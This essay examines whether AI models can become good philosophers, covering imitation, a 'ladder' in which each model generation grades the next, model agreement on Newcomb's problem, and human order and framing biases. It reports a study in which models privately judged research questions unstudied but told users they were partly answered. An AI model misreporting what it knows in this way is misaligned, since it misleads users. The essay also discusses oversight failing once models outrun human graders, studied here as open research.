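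Neither study shows a model inventing an entirely new way of thinking. Zhang and colleagues say that averaging out errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions that no human expert could, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. In mathematics, AI systems have since gone well beyond the people whose writing they learned from, but they also learned from proof checkers.

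### What the written record leaves out

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, under the heading "Replicate the trajectory with ML?", Dai objected that human writing isn't a complete record of how people do philosophy. Dai had compared humanity's philosophical tradition to a machine that keeps revising its answers and may eventually settle on the right ones. If we had one such machine and no other way of answering our most important questions, we would want to copy it. If we couldn't open it up to see how it worked, we might train a model on its visible behaviour.

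Dai sees two problems with this. First, the machine may have internal states that never appear in its output, which would make them hard for a model to learn. Second, without understanding the original, nobody could tell whether the copy was good enough. It might match the original for years and then settle on different answers.

To make the first problem more concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

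- A. Thinkers propose new ideas, arguments and objections.
- B. They evaluate the ideas that they already have.
- C. What they have read and thought changes them, in ways that affect how they do A and B afterwards.

For example, a philosopher who has just read Gettier may start checking whether each definition of knowledge she reads counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Her next paper will contain the counterexample she found, but it may not mention this new habit or the many ideas she threw away.

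Dai grants that it might work to train a model on B alone, then have a computer search for the arguments the model rates most highly. But Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out A and C wouldn't lead to disaster, especially in the long run. Dai expected A to be hard to learn because there are too few examples of people having important new ideas, and C to be hard because nobody can observe it.

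The chess experiment is some evidence against the point about hidden states. The models never saw a board, but when Zhang and colleagues examined one of them, they found that its internal activity reflected which side was winning and even who was playing. It had learned about things that its training data didn't state. But a list of chess moves determines the position of the pieces, while a published article is a much poorer guide to what its author was thinking.

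People also learn philosophy without being able to look inside other people's minds. Students get better at it by reading, talking and writing essays. A commenter on Daily Nous cited research suggesting that human brains may unconsciously predict what comes next, much as language models do. If that is right, learning by prediction doesn't rule out becoming a philosopher. But a student may be able to fill in what philosophers leave out because she has the same kind of brain as they do, while a model has to reconstruct it from text.

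One of Dai's critics asked in an online discussion why the existing literature plus human evaluation shouldn't be enough to teach a model philosophy. The model would learn what philosophy looks like from the literature, and human judges would steer it towards the better examples. The critic also suspected that telling good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good is one case of a general problem, since an AI system could also propose economic policies that only look good. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but that some philosophical mistakes might be permanent, for instance if a society used powerful technology to lock in its current values.

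The critic's proposal has held up fairly well since that exchange. Models now produce arguments in any quantity, so Dai's worry about generating ideas applies mainly to the rare ones that change a field. Models' scores for rating critiques have risen steadily, which suggests that they are learning to judge arguments. They also write out long chains of reasoning in which an early objection can change what they try next, so they may be developing their own way of changing their minds. But if that process isn't copied from humans, we have even less reason to assume that it will lead models to the conclusions careful humans would reach. Dai's second problem is therefore as serious as it was in 2019.

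### The Dennett model

An early experiment tested how well a model could imitate a single philosopher. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, extra training on the works of Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, they took four of the model's answers, without picking out the good ones, and asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

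Random guessing would identify Dennett's answer 20% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Someone who recognized Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would do about as well as the experts. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

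*On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) notes that the blog readers and experts did worse than the researchers had expected. It also describes an earlier study in which people could tell GPT-2's writing from a human's 58% of the time but did no better than chance with GPT-3. Compared with those earlier results, the philosophers identified Dennett notably often.

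The experiment tested whether the answers sounded like Dennett, and a poor answer can sound like him. A philosopher with a large body of work has already said something about most questions an interviewer might ask, so a model can do well on this test by restating it. If the experts had never been able to tell the model's answers from Dennett's, the model would have reached the imitation ceiling for one man without showing any sign that it could see where he was wrong.

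### Original work

By 2026, at least one journal had published a philosophy article written largely by a model. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein compares his role to a domineering supervisor's when co-writing with a doctoral student. The article lists him as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

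This is impressive, and goes well beyond guessing what Dennett would say. But Goldstein contributed the idea that the article defends and decided which drafts were good enough. We can also infer little from one success about how often such attempts fail. To learn more, we would need records of who did what in many projects, including the unsuccessful ones. Loi's (2025) article in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, which grew out of AI-assisted dialogue, offers a model for such records. It describes the process and includes a procedure for reproducing it.

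Philosophers don't seem to think that models are making important discoveries in philosophy yet. In Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one contributor argues that a philosophy paper that gives readers understanding deserves publication whoever or whatever wrote it, just as a mathematical proof does. But the contributor says that AI has generated important results in mathematics and only that it might do so in philosophy. In mid-2026, Bentham's Bulldog rated models' answers to philosophical questions as better than those of most undergraduates and somewhat worse than those of PhD students.

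Evidence of originality is better in other fields. *AInstein* (2025) took research problems from 1,214 papers at a machine learning conference and asked models to solve them using only what they had learned in training. The models found valid solutions more than 70% of the time, as judged by another model, and at most 19% of their answers rediscovered the published solution. Human experts rated the models' solutions as significantly more original than the published ones. So models can produce ideas that aren't simply copies of what people wrote. But the models started with clearly stated problems. A philosopher often has to find the problem first, and no one can check her solution by running a program.

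Models also tend to make new questions sound familiar. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to judge whether anyone had studied these questions before, it correctly judged 98% unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and otherwise made the questions sound partly answered. Building the answers from the model's separate judgments raised that 8% to 95%.

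The questions weren't about philosophy, but the same habit would matter there. Someone with an unusual idea about consciousness might give up on it after a model says that several authors have already covered it. Among 22 models that read identical papers, the more capable ones judged novelty better but had a larger gap between what they could judge and what they told users, so at least in this case the weakness didn't come from a lack of ability.

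### The escalating ladder

Suppose that imitation can produce a model about as good as a sharp human philosopher. The plan by which Bentham's Bulldog hopes to go further, with each generation of models grading a better one, is called the escalating ladder:

1. Human philosophers design tests of philosophical skill, and developers modify their models to do better on them.
2. This continues until the models are as good as human philosophers can reliably judge, which may be somewhat better than most philosophers are.
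3. Those models then design the tests for the next generation and grade it, and so on.

Adelstein allows one exception to the rule that graders should ignore whether they agree with an answer. Some conclusions, such as that the Earth is flat, are so absurd that the reasoning behind them must have gone wrong. Developers could also train several different models at each stage and trust an answer more when the models agree on it.

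The plan works only if each generation can recognize better philosophy than it can produce. Progress stops at the first generation that can't. Adelstein admits that this could happen at some level, but would find it a bit surprising, because people in many other fields can recognize better work than they can produce.

A ladder could also fail gradually. If each generation had a 95% chance of grading the next one without passing on a lasting mistake, the chance of getting through twenty generations without one would be about 36%. People might not know whether a lasting mistake had been passed on, because the twentieth generation would be far too good at philosophy for them to check it easily.

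In preference training, AI companies already often use one model to score another's answers. They do this without an overall plan or philosophers to design the tests, and the scores may depend partly on what pleases people.

### Is good philosophy easier to recognize than to write?

A mathematical proof can take centuries to find and minutes to check. If philosophy were like that, the ladder would have a good chance of working. But judging arguments may be more like judging chess moves, where confirming that a move is the best one is as hard as finding it.

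One participant in the discussion where this comparison came up objected that if the only reason to believe a move is best is that someone has tried all the others, nobody has learned anything they could use in another game. The participant asked for an example of useful knowledge that isn't far easier to verify than to acquire, and thought that endless arguments and counterarguments weren't a basis for decisions in any case.

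The ladder also requires less than the chess comparison assumes, because a grader only has to know that one argument is better than another, not that it is the best possible. Chess players often make such comparisons, but they rely heavily on results. A weak player who loses ten straight games knows that her opponent is stronger. If she watched two grandmasters and never learned who won, she would have trouble saying which was better. Philosophers are in roughly that position when they compare each other's work.

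The gap in difficulty between producing good philosophy and recognizing it probably depends on the kind of philosophy. Gettier's counterexamples took a long time to find, but most philosophers could see their force in an afternoon. The experts who rated critiques for Cooper and colleagues also agreed about most of them after discussion. Refutations are therefore a good subject for the ladder, and models that climbed it might become extremely good at finding flaws. Recognizing a true theory is much harder. Philosophers have read Kant and Bentham for two hundred years without settling which of them was closer to the truth about morality, and a grader that could tell would already have solved much of the problem.

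On the September 2026 Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse and Adelstein discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since its work would be beyond their level. We can tell that a chess program is superhuman because it beats us, but a superhuman philosopher might just seem to be making strange claims for reasons we find hard to follow.

A related danger, discussed on the podcast, is that selecting against conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in mediocre moral views. The flat-Earth exception in Adelstein's own plan could have this effect. Aristotle was a great philosopher, but he defended slavery. If he had graded the first generation of models, he might have treated the conclusion that slavery is wrong as a sign of bad reasoning. Without the exception, though, graders would have to give high marks to any sufficiently clever argument for an appalling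 conclusion.

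## Whether more capable models agree on philosophical questions

Adelstein's ladder would rely partly on agreement between different models. Agreement is attractive as evidence because it is easy to measure. Anyone can check whether Claude and Gemini give the same answer to Newcomb's problem, even though nobody has an answer key for it. If greater capability helps a reasoner find philosophical truths, models should also converge, meaning that they agree with one another more often as they become more capable.

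Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a probability *p* of being right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

If two models answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, they will agree on 52% of the questions, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82%. We should therefore expect agreement to rise if models are getting better at philosophy, but also if they are merely becoming more alike.

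### What eight votes out of ten are worth

Suppose ten models consider whether moral claims can be true, and eight of them answer yes. If each model is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, we can compare how likely this vote would be under each answer:

(0.7⁸ × 0.3²) / (0.3⁸ × 0.7²) = (0.7 / 0.3)⁶ ≈ 161

The vote favours "yes" by about 160 to 1. Someone who started out undecided should now be more than 99% confident.

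But the models may all have learned their answer from the same books, in which case they count as a single voter who answered yes. The evidence then favours yes by only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, and the same person should be 70% confident. In an intermediate case, where the ten models count as five independent voters, four in favour and one against, the evidence favours yes by about 13 to 1.

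The 70% figure is also a guess. On a question where the wrong answer is tempting, each model might be right only 40% of the time. If ten models voted independently and eight chose "yes", the votes would then favour "no" by about 11 to 1.

### Why models might agree without being right

Rival companies train their models on much of the same text, so a view that is common online will be in the training data of all of them. Developers also train some models on the output of others, so when those models agree, it is partly because one was trained to copy the other.

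Preference training could also push models in the same direction. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, using a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The earlier version scored within the normal human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it on "enticing". The finished assistant scored significantly lower on those first three scales. Eight other models from six companies also scored below the human average on all four scales, so assistant training may tend to produce a bleak outlook. The evidence includes only one before-and-after comparison, and the questions are closer to temperament than to philosophy, but the comparison shows how companies could unintentionally give their models a shared opinion.

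Training can even change a model's position on a philosophical question without containing any philosophy. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers took Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, and had it play games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. A copy that defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If a fraction *c* of the copies cooperate, the average scores are

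cooperator: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

defector: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

Defectors always score one point more than cooperators, even though everyone would be better off if all the copies cooperated. Reinforcement learning favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average, so it favoured defection and the causal reasoning that supports it.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. The researchers also gave Kimi the 130 attitude questions from DTBench, the decision theory test whose capability questions count towards the CRI. Kimi moved from the evidential answer to the causal one on 24 of them, and the other way on only 2. Nobody had given it a new argument for causal decision theory. If several companies trained their models on competitive games like these, the models might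 converge on causal decision theory whether or not it is correct. The researchers stress that they designed the games to make the effect easy to observe, and that the pressure in ordinary training may be much weaker.

Models sometimes agree because they both hedge, taking a bit of each side, and this kind of agreement tells us very little. In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal January 2025 test of five models, DeepSeek-R1 called aesthetic value "Subjective, with intersubjective trends". It also accepted that mathematical objects exist abstractly, then added that the opposite view offers practical alternatives.

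### How much philosophers agree

The PhilPapers surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, provide a human comparison. The 2009 survey asked 30 questions and, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, went to the regular faculty of leading philosophy departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. The 2020 survey asked 100 questions of a wider group of philosophers who publish in English, and 1,785 took part.

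Philosophers didn't get noticeably closer to agreement about Newcomb's problem between the 2009 and 2020 surveys. In 2009, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one and 47% gave some other answer. In 2020, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. More had taken a side, but the share of two-boxers among them went from about 60% to about 56%. The two groups of philosophers weren't identical, so this small change may mean nothing. Robert Nozick noticed the same split among his friends and students in the 1960s. Nearly all of them thought the answer was obvious, but they were almost evenly divided between one box and two.

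In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers thinks philosophy has converged on the truth about its big questions much less than the hard sciences have. Part of his explanation is that philosophical arguments rarely force anyone to change sides, because a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much else. A mathematician who rejects a theorem, by contrast, has to find a gap in the proof, and a physicist who rejects a well-tested result has to explain away the experiments.

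If Chalmers is right, greater intelligence may not bring agreement. A more capable model might find that rejecting a premise has an unwelcome consequence everyone had overlooked, which would narrow the options. But it might also be better at finding ingenious ways to reject the premise. Agreement about arguments should be easier to reach. Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments because both sides of a debate often agree on which ones are important.

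### Giving the survey to models

Several people have put the 2020 survey's questions to AI models. *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* ran each model five times and compared its answers with those of the philosophers. Every model accepted in every run that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience. Every model would divert a runaway trolley to save more lives, but none would push a man off a footbridge to do so.

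The models often leaned the same way as philosophers, but much further. For example, 62% of philosophers and 90% of model answers accepted that there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, meaning a special difficulty in explaining why brain processes come with experience. On other questions they disagreed. Revising our racial categories was favored in 83% of model answers, but by only 32% of philosophers. The models also leaned towards thinking that there is little philosophical knowledge, which is an odd view for a model that gives the same answer to a disputed question five times out of five. Philosophers leaned towards thinking that there is a lot.

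Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a similar test by the philosopher David Freeborn. He found that most models often agreed with each other even where philosophers were divided, and was surprised that this held for models marketed as differently as Claude and Grok. The models favoured vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat, and their opinions resembled those of "Bayesian rationalists" and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *The AIs seem like EAs*, leading models also answered like effective altruists when asked how they would donate money or choose a moral career, though commenters found that the results depended heavily on the wording.

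Rationalists and effective altruists are small groups that publish many arguments on the open web. If capable models agree with them, it may be because these groups are right about many things and the models can recognize that. But models would probably express much the same views if they were repeating whatever was plentiful and carefully written in their training data.

Models agreed less on a broader questionnaire. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked eight models 42 questions about topics such as human nature, knowledge and the purpose of life, with 119 possible positions across the questions. They asked each question ten times. The models agreed on about half of the positions, counting those that every model rejected. Some of the shared answers sound like compromises, for example that people are both rational and irrational. The models disagreed most about whether morality has a transcendent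 source, whether the group should come before the individual, and whether tradition is a source of knowledge. The researchers treat the models as a population but warn that they "are not independent draws", because the models share training data and methods.

### Imitating philosophers who disagree

Models also understate disagreement among philosophers when asked to simulate them. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the profiles of 277 real philosophers, including their specialities and where they got their doctorates, and asked seven models to answer the PhilPapers questions as each philosopher would. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, compared with 0.026 to 0.043 for the models' answers. The models also exaggerated how much specialists in the same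 subject agree.

The models could give such uniform answers even if they represented philosophers' disagreements accurately. Suppose 60% of philosophers with a certain profile are physicalists. The best single guess about each of them is "physicalist", so even a perfectly informed guesser would make the whole group look unanimous. Shi and Haupt also set the models' temperature to 0, which hides minority answers in the same way. But when they gave a model extra training on philosophers' real answers, the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, even though the connections between a simulated philosopher's opinions became more realistic.

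A user who asks a model to survey expert opinion could therefore conclude that a question is closer to settled than it is. If later models are then trained on models' essays, the apparent consensus could grow without anyone finding a new argument.

### One-boxers and the experts

Newcomb's problem provides the best evidence on whether agreement grows with capability. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, seven leading models of early 2026, each from a different company, all took one box and all gave the thirder answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. If each model had been right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would have agreed on a given question only about 8% of the time. So either the models are far more accurate than that, or something other than the truth explains their agreement.

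The post lists several possible causes. The training text may favour one-boxing, or human raters may reward it because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative. One-boxing may come more easily to a system that reasons in words, or it may accompany habits that help on other tasks. Or the models may choose one-boxing because it is right. A commenter adds that models are trained on a lot of text about how predictable models are, so they may readily assume that nobody can outwit the predictor.

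Caspar Oesterheld and others reported in 2024 that more capable models were more likely to give evidential answers, such as taking one box in Newcomb's problem. They considered whether all models lean the same way and the weaker ones are too confused to express it. To check, they looked at scenarios for which they had both capability and attitude questions. A model's general skill helped predict its attitude even after they allowed for how well it understood the particular scenario, so confusion about the scenarios didn't explain the whole trend.

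The pattern persists in newer models. Across all the models in the team's recent comparison, the correlation between skill at decision theory and preference for evidential answers is about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Leaving out Anthropic's models barely changes it. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone and 0.55 among OpenAI's. But among Anthropic's flagship models, this preference correlates just as closely with release date, so anything that changed steadily from one Claude to the next could explain the trend. One suggestion is that Anthropic trains on increasing amounts of text influenced by LessWrong, where a 2013 survey found about nine one-boxers for every two-boxer.

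*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports convergence in preferences more generally. The researchers had models choose between pairs of outcomes, inferred the values that best explained the choices, and found that these values became more alike as models became more capable. They argue that the values are coherent and go beyond "parroting training biases". But coherent preferences can still come from shared training, and a model forced to choose between two outcomes will produce a preference whether or not it already had one.

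The models agree on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which puts them at odds with human specialists, since 73% of the decision theorists in the 2020 survey were two-boxers. Counting votes can't settle the matter, because neither group's votes are independent. Decision theorists, for instance, read the same papers and teach one another's students. Treating the votes as independent gives implausible odds. If each voter were 70% accurate, the seven models would favour one-boxing by about 380 to 1, while the 48 decision theorists, with about 35 for two boxes and 10 for one, would favour two-boxing by more than a billion to one.

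Still, the experts' opinion deserves some weight because they have spent years on the arguments, and a model's disagreement with them needs a reason. One possible reason is that the experts mostly think about humans facing a strange predictor, while models may have to deal with actual copies of themselves. That difference would justify studying cases with copies carefully, but it doesn't show that the experts are wrong about the original puzzle.

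### The same answer for different reasons

The author of the one-boxing post also changed the puzzle, replacing the $1,000,000 with $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation becomes

one box: 0.99 × 1,001 = 990.99

two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001 = 1,010.01

Evidential decision theory now recommends taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to two boxes, and Kimi K2.5 also switched. Grok 4 got almost the same numbers but still took one box. Claude Opus 4.5 also stayed with one box, arguing that the logical structure was unchanged, although it acknowledged that the argument for two boxes had become more tempting.

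The author regards Grok as the more principled of the two models that did the calculation. But the rule that justified one-boxing in the original puzzle recommends two-boxing here, so it is unclear what principle Grok was following. Claude's answer is correct if the predictor is nearly perfect, but the change in payoffs matters a lot if it is only very good. These differences did not appear in the famous version, which all the models answered the same way. If agreement is supposed to show that models are right, variations like this one are a better test than puzzles that appear many times in every model's training data.

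Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also agreed on the best decision theory, each choosing functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Under this theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used. In Newcomb's problem, that includes the predictor's forecast, so the agent should take one box. Yet in another informal test, Fable took two boxes under the standard wording and switched to one when the tester told it to ignore what most philosophers think, so its answer apparently depended partly on whose opinion it was deferring to.

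A hundred identical answers from one model should count as one answer when measuring agreement between models. They show that the model is stable when someone repeats the question, but its answers are much less likely to stay the same when someone rephrases the question or gives the model a different role. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that their eight models' answers varied little from one run to the next. But a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care shifted the models on more than half of the worldview positions, making them more inclined to accept determinism and the relativity of truth, for example. Even the single sentence "You are a philosopher" moved them towards a more spiritual view of reality.

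Many people would also change some of their answers after a week at a meditation retreat, but a philosopher should be able to explain why she changed her mind. A prompt about mindfulness contains no new evidence about determinism that would justify a different answer.

### Perhaps there is nothing to converge on

The argument so far has assumed that philosophical questions have right answers. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the philosopher Daniel Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy is building up a "pile of truths". He argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia, and that theories that were supposedly refuted keep returning. He thinks philosophy resembles literature more than science because it expresses its author's outlook and voice.

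If Kaufman is right, agreement among models is not a sign of progress and may even be a loss, as it would be if ten novelists all wrote the same novel.

One commenter on his post replied that this is a selection effect, because questions such as whether matter is made of atoms stopped counting as philosophy once people answered them. The commenter also counts the rejection of slavery as a permanent gain. Someone replied that a moral consensus can collapse quickly, as recent politics suggests. That is a fair warning about how secure the consensus is, but if people accepted slavery again, most of us would say they had made a mistake, not that there had never been anything to know.

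Another commenter suggested that philosophy accumulates results even on questions it can't answer. We may not know which theory of the mind is true, but we know which objections each theory faces and which versions of it fail. This seems the most defensible reading of philosophy's record. Models could likewise agree more and more about which conclusions follow from which premises, and which arguments are bad, without ever agreeing about free will. Comparing only their final answers would then miss most of what they had learned.

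Agreement among today's models wouldn't refute Kaufman, because their shared training could make them agree even if there were no truths to find. Lasting disagreement wouldn't prove him right either, since the models might not be good enough yet.

### Telling the explanations apart

If capability brings philosophical insight, more capable models should agree even when their training differs. For example, a model trained mostly on academic journals and one trained mostly on Chinese classics should agree more as they become more capable. They should also agree on new puzzles that nobody has written about, and their answers should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

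Sceptics should predict that opinions will follow training. Models that learned from one another or from the same raters would agree, while those with separate origins would continue to differ, each becoming more consistent in its own view, like the ideal utilitarian and the ideal Kantian. Kimi's shift towards causal decision theory fits this prediction. So does Lopez-Sola and colleagues' finding that the only models to endorse collectivism were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, the two Chinese models in the sample. Claude Opus 5, one of the two most capable models in the group, also had a more positive view of the world than the rest, close to the human average. If capability made these models converge, we might have expected the strongest ones to be nearer the middle of the group.

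The trend in DTBench is the best evidence on the other side because it holds across companies. Developers could test whether it reflects insight by removing discussions of Newcomb's problem from the training text of models of different sizes, then explaining the puzzle to them. If the larger models still preferred one box, imitation of LessWrong would be a much less plausible explanation. Developers could also train models only on text from before Gettier's paper and check whether the stronger ones were quicker to doubt that knowledge is justified true belief.

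Having models debate each other is an easier test. A commenter on *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* describes a debate in which GPT-5 defended moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, and Claude Opus 4.1 argued against it but eventually conceded. This could mean that realism has the better arguments, that GPT-5 was the better debater, or that Opus was too agreeable. Repeating the debate many times with the sides swapped would help to separate these explanations. If realism kept winning whichever model defended it, its arguments would be part of the reason. But if GPT-5 won from either side, the models' agreement would not be evidence for or against realism.

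## What human intelligence and philosophical judgment show

If general reasoning ability is enough to make someone a good philosopher, clever and highly educated people should judge philosophical questions better than others do. Researchers can test this, but nobody has a list of correct answers to score people against, so most studies look for signs of unreliable judgment instead. For example, if the order in which someone reads two moral cases changes her verdict on one of them, her judgment is unreliable, whatever the right verdict is.

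### The expertise defence

In the early 2000s, some philosophers began running experiments on how ordinary people react to thought experiments. The reactions often depended on order, wording and other things that shouldn't matter. This was a problem for philosophers who use such reactions as evidence, and many of them replied with what is now called the expertise defence. They said that the experimenters had mostly tested undergraduates, and that trained philosophers should judge cases better, much as lawyers apply legal concepts better than the public does. Williamson is among those who have argued this. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that experiments can test both of the defence's claims, that philosophers' verdicts differ from other people's and that they are better.

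An early test counted against the defence. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases, such as stopping a runaway trolley by throwing a switch and stopping it by pushing a man off a footbridge. The order of the cases changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It even seemed to change the philosophers' principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of helping others than as a side effect of helping them. Of the philosophers who read the cases in one order, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read them in the other order.

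In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, using a design meant to help the philosophers do better. Everyone rated the switch case and a case where someone stops the runaway vehicle by either pushing a man into its path or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Most people dislike the pushing in either order, but those who have just condemned it tend to judge the switch more harshly too. Across both groups, 24% rated pushing and switching the same when they read about the switch first, compared with 45% when they read about it second.

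Philosophers showed about the same order effects as everyone else, and specialists in ethics did no better. When the switch case came second rather than first, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% to 56% among ethicists and from 42% to 52% among other philosophers. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that specialising helps.

The study also included a famous test of whether wording affects people's choices. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. Some participants read instead that 600 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options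 described deaths, but only 32% did when they described lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were encouraged to imagine other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they already knew about framing effects (the influence of wording) were just as susceptible, as were those who claimed to be experts on them.

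The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may be responding sensibly to the wording. Someone could read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200 and "600 people will die" as at least 600, and her preferences should then change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same words should then have the same effect whenever people read them. But people's preferences moved closer to an even split when they had just seen a similar case with the opposite wording. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

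### Where philosophers may do better

Not every finding against philosophers has held up. Tobia and colleagues tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves. In one case, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives, but offers a visitor the chance to kill one of them and save the rest. The other case is the trolley problem with a switch. Some participants read about "you", and others about "Jim" or "John". The table gives the percentages who said yes. The undergraduates' answers about the trolley come from an earlier study.

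| Question | Wording | Philosophers | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the visitor shoot one captive? | "you" | 36% | 19% |
| Must the visitor shoot one captive? | "Jim" | 9% | 53% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | "you" | 89% | 65% |
| May the bystander throw the switch? | "John" | 64% | 90% |

Both groups changed their answers, but in opposite directions. A defender could say that philosophers trust their own motives more than Jim's. Tobia and colleagues reply that this would help only if philosophers had better motives. The experiments were small, with 62 philosophers in one and 49 in the other. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, looked for the effect in a much larger study and didn't find it in philosophers or laypeople.

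The larger study tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases, and its results slightly support the expertise defence. In one case, Carl could save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark would then go towards a fisherman and kill him. Laypeople were more willing to say that Carl should make the noises when the question mentioned the five people he would save than when it mentioned the fisherman he would kill. Ethicists showed no significant effect in this case, but they did when choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, as philosophers had in the disease case.

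Across all five biases, the effects were somewhat smaller for ethicists, but the difference could be due to chance. The shark result is also weaker than it sounds, because an effect of about the same size in both groups can be statistically significant in only one. Horvath and Wiegmann nevertheless think that ethicists have a real advantage in some cases, but that nobody can identify those cases by reflection alone.

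Experts' judgments about free will also vary with temperament, which is no evidence about whether people have free will. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that extraverted experts tended to judge cases about free will differently from introverted experts, as extraverts and introverts do among the public.

Defenders of philosophers have two further replies. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, argues that expertise with thought experiments depends on considering the scenarios in the right way, which a questionnaire may not allow. A philosopher writing a paper has months to compare a case with others, and her colleagues criticize her verdict before and after she publishes it, so a 15-second pause is a poor substitute. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, disputes the common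 complaint that philosophers get too little feedback to become experts. But much of their feedback comes from other philosophers, who may share their mistakes.

Nearly all of these experiments test judgments about particular cases, which are only one part of philosophical competence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence. That skill is closer to what LMCA, the collection of rated critiques, tests in AI models. So philosophers may well be better than other people at judging whether an argument's premises support its conclusion, but no better at judging the premises themselves.

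Models learn from what philosophers write, so a bias in philosophers' verdicts could end up in the models. Textbooks usually present the trolley problem's switch case before its footbridge case, the order that makes people most likely to judge the two differently. Every model in a 2026 survey was willing to divert the trolley but not to push the man, which matches the pattern this order encourages. The models' agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident that the cases should be treated differently, though there may be excellent reasons to do so.

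### Intelligence and taking one's own side

Both groups in the 2015 study had graduate degrees, so the comparison shows something about philosophical training but very little about intelligence. Psychologists have tested the effect of intelligence more directly by studying myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, produce arguments and test hypotheses in ways that favour what one already believes. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews research using many different tasks and concludes that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one study it describes, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and the imbalance was just as large among those with greater cognitive ability. These findings give some reason to doubt that intelligence alone produces good philosophers.

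The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing effects and several other classic biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. People who read both versions of the disease puzzle may notice that they are the same, and intelligence may help them notice, but people who read only one have to think of the other themselves. Philosophers, too, usually have to come up with the alternative description of their problem themselves.

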